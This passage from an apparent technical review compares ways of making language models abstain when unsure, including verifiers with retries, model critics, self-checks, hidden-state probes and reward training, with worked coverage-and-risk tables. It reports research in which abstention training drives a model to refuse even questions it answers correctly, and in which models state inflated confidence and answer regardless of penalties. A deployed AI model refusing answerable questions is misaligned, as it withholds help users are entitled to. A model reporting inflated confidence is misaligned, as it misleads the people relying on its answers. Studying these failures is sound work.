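If the system retries after each rejection, it will eventually answer nearly every question, including those it should have declined. Suppose the 100 questions consist of 75 easy ones, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 25 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%. The last three columns use the earlier scoring, in which a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 20 points.

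| Tries allowed | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63.0 | 6.0 | 8.7% | 57 | 45 | −57 |
| 2 | 85% | 75.0 | 9.5 | 11.3% | 65 | 46 | −116 |
| 3 | 90% | 77.9 | 12.0 | 13.3% | 66 | 42 | −162 |
| 10 | 99% | 81.2 | 17.8 | 18.0% | 63 | 28 | −274 |
| No limit | 100% | 81.5 | 18.5 | 18.5% | 63 | 26 | −288 |

Unlimited retries triple the number of wrong answers, and nearly all of the increase comes from the hard questions. The retries add little cost, since the average question needs 1.8 tries, or 2.6 cents plus the verifier's cost. The best number of tries is three at a penalty of 1 and two at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 20, the system should not use this verifier to answer at all.

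Retrying works well with a much stricter verifier. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, unlimited retries would give 100% coverage at a risk of about 0.3%. The average question would take 3.7 tries and cost 5 cents. But on a question so hard that the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, more than half of the answers this verifier accepted would be wrong. Retrying is safe only when the verifier's rate of accepting wrong answers is far below the model's chance of answering correctly.

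*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave an early account of this limit and measured it on programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each task in one benchmark and 50 in another. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and a larger set of tests determined which solutions were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

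Weaker models' passing solutions were more likely to be wrong. For several of them, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even ignoring compute use. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by the mix of task difficulties, as in the table above. The model solves easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries go to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. For some models, though, the error rate rose only slowly with more tries.

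Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, make the more general claim that with unlimited retries, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. This is true for a single question. For a mixture of questions, precision measured in one pass overestimates the final accuracy, because hard questions get more retries. In the example above, precision in one pass is 91.3%, but accuracy with unlimited retries is only 81.5%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, avoids this error by calculating the result for each task before averaging.

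### Which checks are strict enough?

A proof checker comes closest to an ideal verifier. If it accepts a formal proof, the theorem is proved, so a system can keep trying proofs until one passes or its budget runs out. But the formal statement may not match the question the user asked in ordinary language, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

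Some randomised tests have a known error rate. To check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, Freivalds' test picks a random column r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong product passes one test at most half the time, and five independent tests at most about 3% of the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, if a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random finds a problem at least 5% of the time, however persuasively a model defends the schedule.

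Unit tests and source checks give weaker assurance, because tests can miss a case and a source can be wrong or fail to cover the point. Long answers also cost more to check. At a cent per search, checking the seven claims in one of the short biographies discussed earlier would cost at least 7 cents. *T1* (2025) uses tools to help small models filter out wrong answers. It proves that, in a simple case where the model is right half the time, rejecting more wrong answers improves the final choice.

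### What model verifiers miss

Model verifiers are often much less strict than the one in the example. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the judges accepted on average 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, these rates would give 80% coverage at 19% risk.

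Adding more judge calls did not help on these problems. If two checks were independent and each accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, requiring both to accept would lower the risk from 8.7% to 2.1%, at 58% coverage. But the judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which gives a slightly higher risk than a single call. On GPQA, nine calls did help, accepting a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones.

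In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers. The verifiers recognised right answers less often on hard problems, so a selective system would withhold more of its right answers there. How often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, but they missed more of the errors made by stronger models. In some settings GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than a model with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much.

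Iyengar found the same pattern with programming tests. The share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs were less reliable. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and every right program passes. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

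Using a verifier from another model family usually helps. Lu and colleagues compared solvers and verifiers from several families on nine benchmarks. The gain was largest when the two came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models gained especially little from checking themselves, perhaps because they already do so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The larger gain across families also fits the earlier finding that different models tend to be consistently wrong in different ways.

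### More answers or more checking?

A system could instead use its verification compute to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. If a system writes S solutions and checks each V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, it uses as much compute as generating S(1 + λV) solutions. Checks by their trained critic took up to twice as many tokens as a solution. At that upper limit, eight solutions with 32 checks each use as much compute as 520 solutions without checks.

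Earlier comparisons had left out the compute used by the critic, which made critics look efficient. When Singhi and colleagues counted it, Llama 3.1 8B with a critic needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting on competition mathematics, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B needed four times as much to match voting and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%. Critics helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. Even then, the best split of compute favoured generating solutions over checking them. With ten times the compute, it used about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

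Scoring models avoid most of this cost. On the 2025 AIME problems, Montgomery and colleagues compared ways to choose among 32 solutions:

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

Choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than voting, because a single confident mistake by the scoring model can decide the result. Combining scores with votes did slightly better than voting alone and used 2% more compute. The gain was 2.5 points, which is less than one problem is worth on a 30-problem test, but three other question sets also showed gains. The combination also beat a critic at small compute budgets, but the critic did better at large ones, where extra solutions add little.

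Iyengar found that no fixed rule for dividing compute between solutions and judge calls works in every setting. When a judge call and a solution counted equally toward the budget, one call per answer was almost ideal on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short of the best allocation on GPQA. A fixed nine calls per answer was never best. A method that first measured the models and judges on a labelled sample came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in every setting.

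These comparisons measure how many questions a system gets right and give no credit for abstaining, so they can make a useful filter look harmful. When Iyengar used a verifier to filter single attempts by a programming agent, the share of issues it resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes. The filter might still be worthwhile if wrong fixes cause serious problems.

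### A critic that decides whether to answer

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a critic directly on selective answering. One model defends its answer with three to five claims that can be checked. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The system answers only if the critic accepts and the first model never changed its answer. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic:

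| Rule for answering | Calls | Coverage | Risk | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call plays both roles | 1 | 63% | 16.1% | 53 | 10 |
| Critic accepts | about 3 | 77% | 15.8% | 65 | 12 |
| Critic must challenge at least once | about 6 | 65% | 10.1% | 58 | 7 |
| Eight samples all agree | 8 | 72% | 8.5% | 66 | 6 |
| Eight samples agree and challenging critic accepts | about 14 | 54% | 3.7% | 52 | 2 |

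The table doesn't support Sedoc and colleagues' conclusion that their method matches eight-sample agreement at a fraction of the cost. With three calls, the critic's risk is nearly twice that of eight samples, and with six, it gives fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones. The critic still has a price advantage that the call counts don't show, because Haiku is the cheaper model.

The critic is more valuable for catching errors that all the samples repeat, as the last row shows. Of Sonnet's 142 unanimous answers, 12 were wrong. The critic rejected 8 of those 12, along with 27 right answers. Those rejections are worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, not counting the extra calls.

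A single attempt with Flash-Lite as the critic had 57% coverage at 2.7% risk and needed about four calls. Retrying up to six times, with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering and the stronger GPT-5.5-pro as the critic, had 75% coverage at the same risk but needed about 29 calls. The critic and the number of attempts both changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retrying.

A critic with too little knowledge can be worse than none. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 31% of Sonnet's answers, and 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it could partly evaluate and accepted those it couldn't. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the critic, accepted answers were again more likely to be right than the others, but the risk was still 41% at 52% coverage.

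### A model that checks its own answer

In the one-call version above, Sonnet always accepted its own answer until the instructions required at least one challenge. A self-check takes less compute if the model doesn't have to write an argument. The model rereads its answer, and the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" is the confidence score.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison scores, which need no second pass, were the average token probability of the chosen option and the probability of the whole option. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that gained most from the self-check. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

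| Questions | Confidence score | AUROC | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token probability | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Whole-option probability | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token probability | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% |
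| TruthfulQA | Whole-option probability | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check cut the risk at 50% coverage to a third of what it was with average token probability. On TruthfulQA, the improvement was small, and whole-option probability, which needs no second pass, did better. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also accept it when checking.

On ARC at 80% coverage, the self-check's risk of 27.1% was close to the lowest it could have reached. It judged the answers chosen by average token probability, 60.2% of which were right, so even a perfect ranking would have left a risk of 24.8%. Whole-option probability reached 23.5% because it also chose different answers, more of which were right. A self-check of those answers might do best of all, but Phalod did not test one.

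Other models gained less or did worse. On TruthfulQA, the self-check lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, so it usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. Rewording the check changed the AUROC of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.548 to 0.620. The self-check also failed for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but that model got only 28% of the ARC questions right, which is close to guessing. Phalod's method of scoring the options may not have suited it.

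### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

A model can also check what it knows before it answers. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) introduces Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which usually takes three calls instead of one:

1. The model lists the information it needs to answer the question.
2. It rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1.
3. If the average rating is at least 0.9, the model answers using the items that passed. Otherwise it abstains.

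Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and five of them on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual queries. The table gives averages over the models for the main version of the method:

| Questions | Method | Calls | Coverage | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Direct answer | 1 | 100% | 87.2 | 12.8 | 12.8% |
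| TruthfulQA | Self-questioning | 3 | 87.6% | 78.7 | 8.9 | 10.3% |
| Natural Questions | Direct answer | 1 | 100% | 59.7 | 40.3 | 40.3% |
| Natural Questions | Self-questioning | 3 | 83.0% | 55.6 | 27.4 | 33.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the models abstained on an average of about 100 questions. They had answered 69% of these correctly when told to reason before answering. Random abstention would have withheld right answers 87% of the time, so the ratings contain some information. But they don't give a developer much control, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

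At 1.4 cents per call, self-questioning costs $2.80 per hundred questions. For each wrong answer avoided on TruthfulQA, the user spends about 72 cents and loses 2.2 right answers. On Natural Questions, the user spends about 22 cents and loses about a third of a right answer. The method is much better value there, mainly because the models made more errors for it to catch.

The TruthfulQA figures may be unreliable. Eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, got between 89.0% and 89.2% right when answering directly. Models of such different ability are unlikely to perform so similarly unless something other than knowledge limits their scores, such as faulty answer labels or a problem in the experiment.

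The direct-answer baseline also had no option to abstain. Şenol did not test a one-call prompt that allowed "I don't know", or use the same three calls for repeated samples. The results therefore show that self-questioning reduces wrong answers, but not whether the two extra calls are necessary.

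## Can a model abstain well without extra inference compute?

A developer can also improve reliability through training done in advance, so that each question still needs only one call. One way is to train a small program, called a probe, that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. Another is to train the model itself to abstain, or to state a confidence that matches its accuracy. Both add little or no compute per question. A probe can do as well as ten extra samples on questions like the ones in the training data, but there is less evidence on new kinds of question, and it is less encouraging.

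### Reading confidence from a single run

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers that the next layer works on. These numbers are also called activations, and a probe takes them as its input.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the usual formula for a linear probe. If u is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length, the estimated probability of an error is σ(w·u). Here w·u is the sum of each number in u times its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns that sum into a probability. For a hidden state of two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1, the sum is 1.9 and the estimated probability is 0.87.

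In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate the probability of a right answer instead:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Save the final hidden state of the last token in each response.
3. Fit the weights on 80% of the questions by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't simply memorise the examples.
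4. Use the other 20% to choose the size of that penalty.

The probe leaves the language model unchanged. Running it takes a few thousand multiplications per question, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion per token. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal et al., 2026) reports timings for a more elaborate classifier that combines information from every layer. The classifier took 0.00007 seconds per example, while a 30-billion-parameter model took 15.75 seconds to generate the output.

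Such classifiers can also need very few labels. Subramani and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell when a 12-billion-parameter model had called software tools correctly. Several classifiers trained on 25 labelled examples did better than two methods that only recalibrate token probability and had 1,000 examples. Their measure of usefulness gives a perfect confidence score 1, and a constant score 0.75 if the model is right half the time. How much the classifiers help depends on the task. Averaged over six models, the best classifier scored 0.88 on tool calls, against 0.78 for recalibrated token probability. The scores were 0.83 and 0.79 on exam questions, and 0.78 and 0.77 on summaries of scientific papers.

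The main obstacle to using a probe is access to the model's hidden states, which anyone can read in an open-weight model but which commercial providers don't normally give their customers. The developers of a closed model do have them, as Subramani and colleagues point out, and could return a probe's estimate with each answer. A probe also fits only the model it was trained on, so each new version needs its own probe.

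### Probes that need no marked answers, or no answer at all

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy, the disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, from a single run. The developer has to draw perhaps ten samples for each training question, but only once. For 2,000 questions, that would cost $280 at the earlier figure of 1.4 cents a sample. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, because the probes learn to predict disagreement rather than correctness. Like semantic entropy, though, they probably miss errors that the model would repeat in every sample.

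The same paper found that semantic entropy is partly predictable before the model writes any tokens. A probe that works this early can save the cost of the whole answer, which is 80 cents for a 20,000-token reasoning trace. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested this on 444 programming tasks. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The probe may largely be recognising difficult kinds of task, which is enough for deciding whether to attempt one but doesn't help much in choosing between two attempts.

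*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model stated an answer, and reported an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the AUROC's standard error is at least 0.04. Surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well across questions, which suggests the hidden states added little to those predictions.

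### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe learns which patterns accompany errors on its training questions, and those patterns may differ on other questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Its AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on six other question sets. For a probe trained on mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.65 on mathematics to 0.53 on other questions, and calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.30.

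The HotpotQA probe was weak even on familiar questions, so its result is little evidence of how well a good probe would transfer. But a larger classifier also transferred poorly. When Damani and colleagues trained a whole 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers, its AUROC fell from 0.78 on mathematics to 0.55 on other subjects. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that its probes generalise better than probes trained on correctness, perhaps because disagreement is more similar across subjects than error is.

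### Telling a model about the penalty

The least compute-intensive way to make a model abstain would be to tell it the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). They offered ten models from 2025 one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and said they would deduct between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. By the rule given earlier, a penalty of 100 means a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

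The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed either. Also telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide when to abstain. The table shows the scores of four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and abstaining on every question would score zero.

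| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Applying the confidence threshold outside the model avoided most of the loss, but all ten models still scored worse than if they had never answered. Their stated confidence was far too high, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. An arithmetic rule outside the model is therefore better than a warning in the prompt, but it needs a calibrated score. Instructions can still help with other tasks. GPT-5.4 mini left many more already-fixed bugs alone when told exactly what to check, whereas the ten models failed at using the penalty for a wrong answer to decide whether to answer.

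### Training with a reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, it always favors guessing over abstaining. As OpenAI points out, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a reward, while "I don't know" has no chance.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It trains with GRPO, which compares responses in the same way as the SURE training described earlier. A response's advantage is how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. For three invented groups of four responses, the table compares this three-way reward with a two-way reward that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

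| Group | Reward | Advantage of a right answer | Of an abstention | Of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Two-way | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Three-way | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Two-way | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Three-way | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention | Two-way | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
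| 3 right, 1 abstention | Three-way | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

The two-way reward never encourages abstention, and training with it soon reduced abstentions almost to zero. The three-way reward encourages abstention when the model's other attempts are mostly wrong and discourages it when they are mostly right.

Wei and colleagues tested this on four sets of factual questions. The coverage and risk below are calculated from their average shares of right and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. R-Tuning, an older method, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it can't answer.

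| Method | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 85% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 53% | 63% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100% | 63% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 52% | 40% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL had nearly the same coverage, but R-Tuning's abstentions did not reduce the risk. TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones than the two-way reward, but two in five of its answers were still wrong. With access to retrieved documents, TruthRL's risk was 30% at 63% coverage.

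OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, given earlier, show a similar trade-off between two commercial models. Out of 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on 52 and o4-mini on 1. Gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good. But this isn't a controlled test of abstention training, because the models differ in other ways. OpenAI's figures also don't include the number of reasoning tokens each model used.

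### Training with a reward for calibrated confidence

RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, makes the model answer every question and state its confidence q. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the extra point for correctness, the average reward for a calibrated answer would be −p(1 − p), and a model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

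Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA. They also asked some versions to write an analysis of their own uncertainty before stating a confidence:

| Training and prompt | Tokens | Accuracy | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward, with analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
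| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the training. At $40 per million tokens, RLCR without the analysis adds less than a tenth of a cent to each answer. The analysis adds another half cent, about a third of the price of a 1.4-cent answer.

Selective answering also depends on how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.69 for RLCR with analysis and 0.50 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the accuracy reward. But that model's token probability, which takes no extra compute, reached 0.72. It was poorly calibrated, though a developer could fix that by recalibrating the scores. RLCR did better on the six other question sets, where its AUROC was 0.68, while token probability fell to 0.60 and the probe to 0.53. Its calibration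 error there was 0.21, which is still too large for a developer to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

Abstention training changes the answers as well as the choice of when to give them. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage, starting from the same model. Here is an invented case in which the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and each method answers 60:

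| | Filter on the starting model | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answers left | 10 | 7 |
| Risk | 16.7% | 11.7% |

The wrong answers that remain are those at the start, minus those withheld, minus the net number corrected. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk:

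risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything, and c is the coverage. A is answering ability, the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given. D is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. In the example, D is 75% for both methods, while A is zero for the filter and 5% for the training. Filtering can't improve A because it doesn't change the answers.

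Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, at 73% coverage, the risk was 16.2% for TruthRL and 22.1% for a semantic-entropy filter. Their distinguishing ability was almost identical, at 86.2% and 86.8%, and the whole gap in risk came from TruthRL's better answers.

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, distinguishing ability was 59% for a filter based on token probability, 75% for a self-check, 85% for semantic entropy and 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine, averaging 5.1 percentage points. This makes sense because its reward still favours right answers over wrong ones and so includes ordinary accuracy training. TruthRL learned when to abstain about as well as semantic entropy does with ten extra samples, but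 it needs no extra compute per question.

One limitation of the split is that it uses the starting model's answers to grade abstentions, so an abstention counts as correct even if the model has since learned the right answer in training.

### Accuracy training plus a probe

If abstention training mainly improves the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a filter to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS. They give the model +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fit a probe to the trained model or measure its semantic entropy. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table shows average risk over the nine combinations, with each row at the coverage that the abstention training produced.

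| Abstention training | Its risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

A probe on the untrained model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but TruthRL was much harder to beat. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

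The comparison between the last two columns is more relevant to inference compute. The probe gave a lower average risk than semantic entropy, even though it needed no extra samples and semantic entropy needed ten per question. Accuracy training had weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training.

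However, these results come from training and testing on the same kind of question each time. Damani and colleagues' probes were close to useless on unfamiliar questions, so a developer shouldn't expect the results to carry over to whatever users ask.

### Why coverage is hard to adjust

A filter lets a developer raise or lower coverage by moving a threshold. After abstention training, the model has one fixed level of coverage, and changing the reward does not reliably change it. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. A higher r should therefore lower the coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models to find out:

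| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed in theory | Coverage, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions | Coverage, Llama on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 79% | 52% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 51% | 43% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 77% | 47% | 46% |

Coverage hardly changed in the first two cases and moved in the wrong direction in the third. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, a reward of −1 for abstaining gave nearly full coverage. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although in theory the model should still have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Raising the reward further made little difference.

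The way GRPO calculates advantages can explain much of this. In a group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the advantage of abstaining is +1.73 whether the abstention earns 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. Zhang and colleagues sampled only five responses per question, so many groups probably contained just two of the three outcomes, and in those groups the exact reward for abstaining has no effect.

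Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when a model rarely answers, GRPO treats every penalty for a wrong answer as if it were 1. A penalty of 4.5 should require 82% confidence, but training then encourages the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

They also describe a more serious failure, in which a model learns to refuse everything. Let p be the probability that the model answers. The reward's effect on this decision is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. Training usually also includes a force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that force shrinks by the same factor. Training can look like it is making progress, because the average reward rises towards zero, while the model learns to abstain on hard questions, does the same on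 easy ones, and gets stuck.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on a mixture of questions where answering everything lost points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer with at least 94% accuracy when forced to. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

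TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included enough questions the model could answer, but that can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 80% of PopQA wrong, so answering everything lost points there too, yet TruthRL ended up answering 20% of the questions instead of none. One difference is that Che and colleagues' models chose between answering and refusing with their first token, while those in the TruthRL experiment reasoned first and could judge each question separately.

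Che and colleagues propose a remedy close to RLCR. The model always answers during training, receives separate rewards for correctness and calibrated confidence, and abstains only once deployed, when its confidence is below a threshold. They recommend weighting correctness more heavily than RLCR does, because a reward of p² gives almost no incentive to improve on questions where p is near zero. With this method, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on answerable questions.

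### A less favourable result for reward training

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B three times with each of four variants of an abstention reward. The prompt stated a confidence threshold t, and a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The variants tested whether it helped to compare more responses at once, to train on each question at several thresholds, or to match the penalty to the stated threshold. Each change raised the average score, but the 99% interval for each gain included zero. Matching the penalty, for example, raised the score by 0.036, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.084, and in one of the three runs the score fell.

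They also trained a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. It needs a short extra pass to read the question and the answer but writes no text. The table gives averages at thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reward-trained variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
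| Calibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
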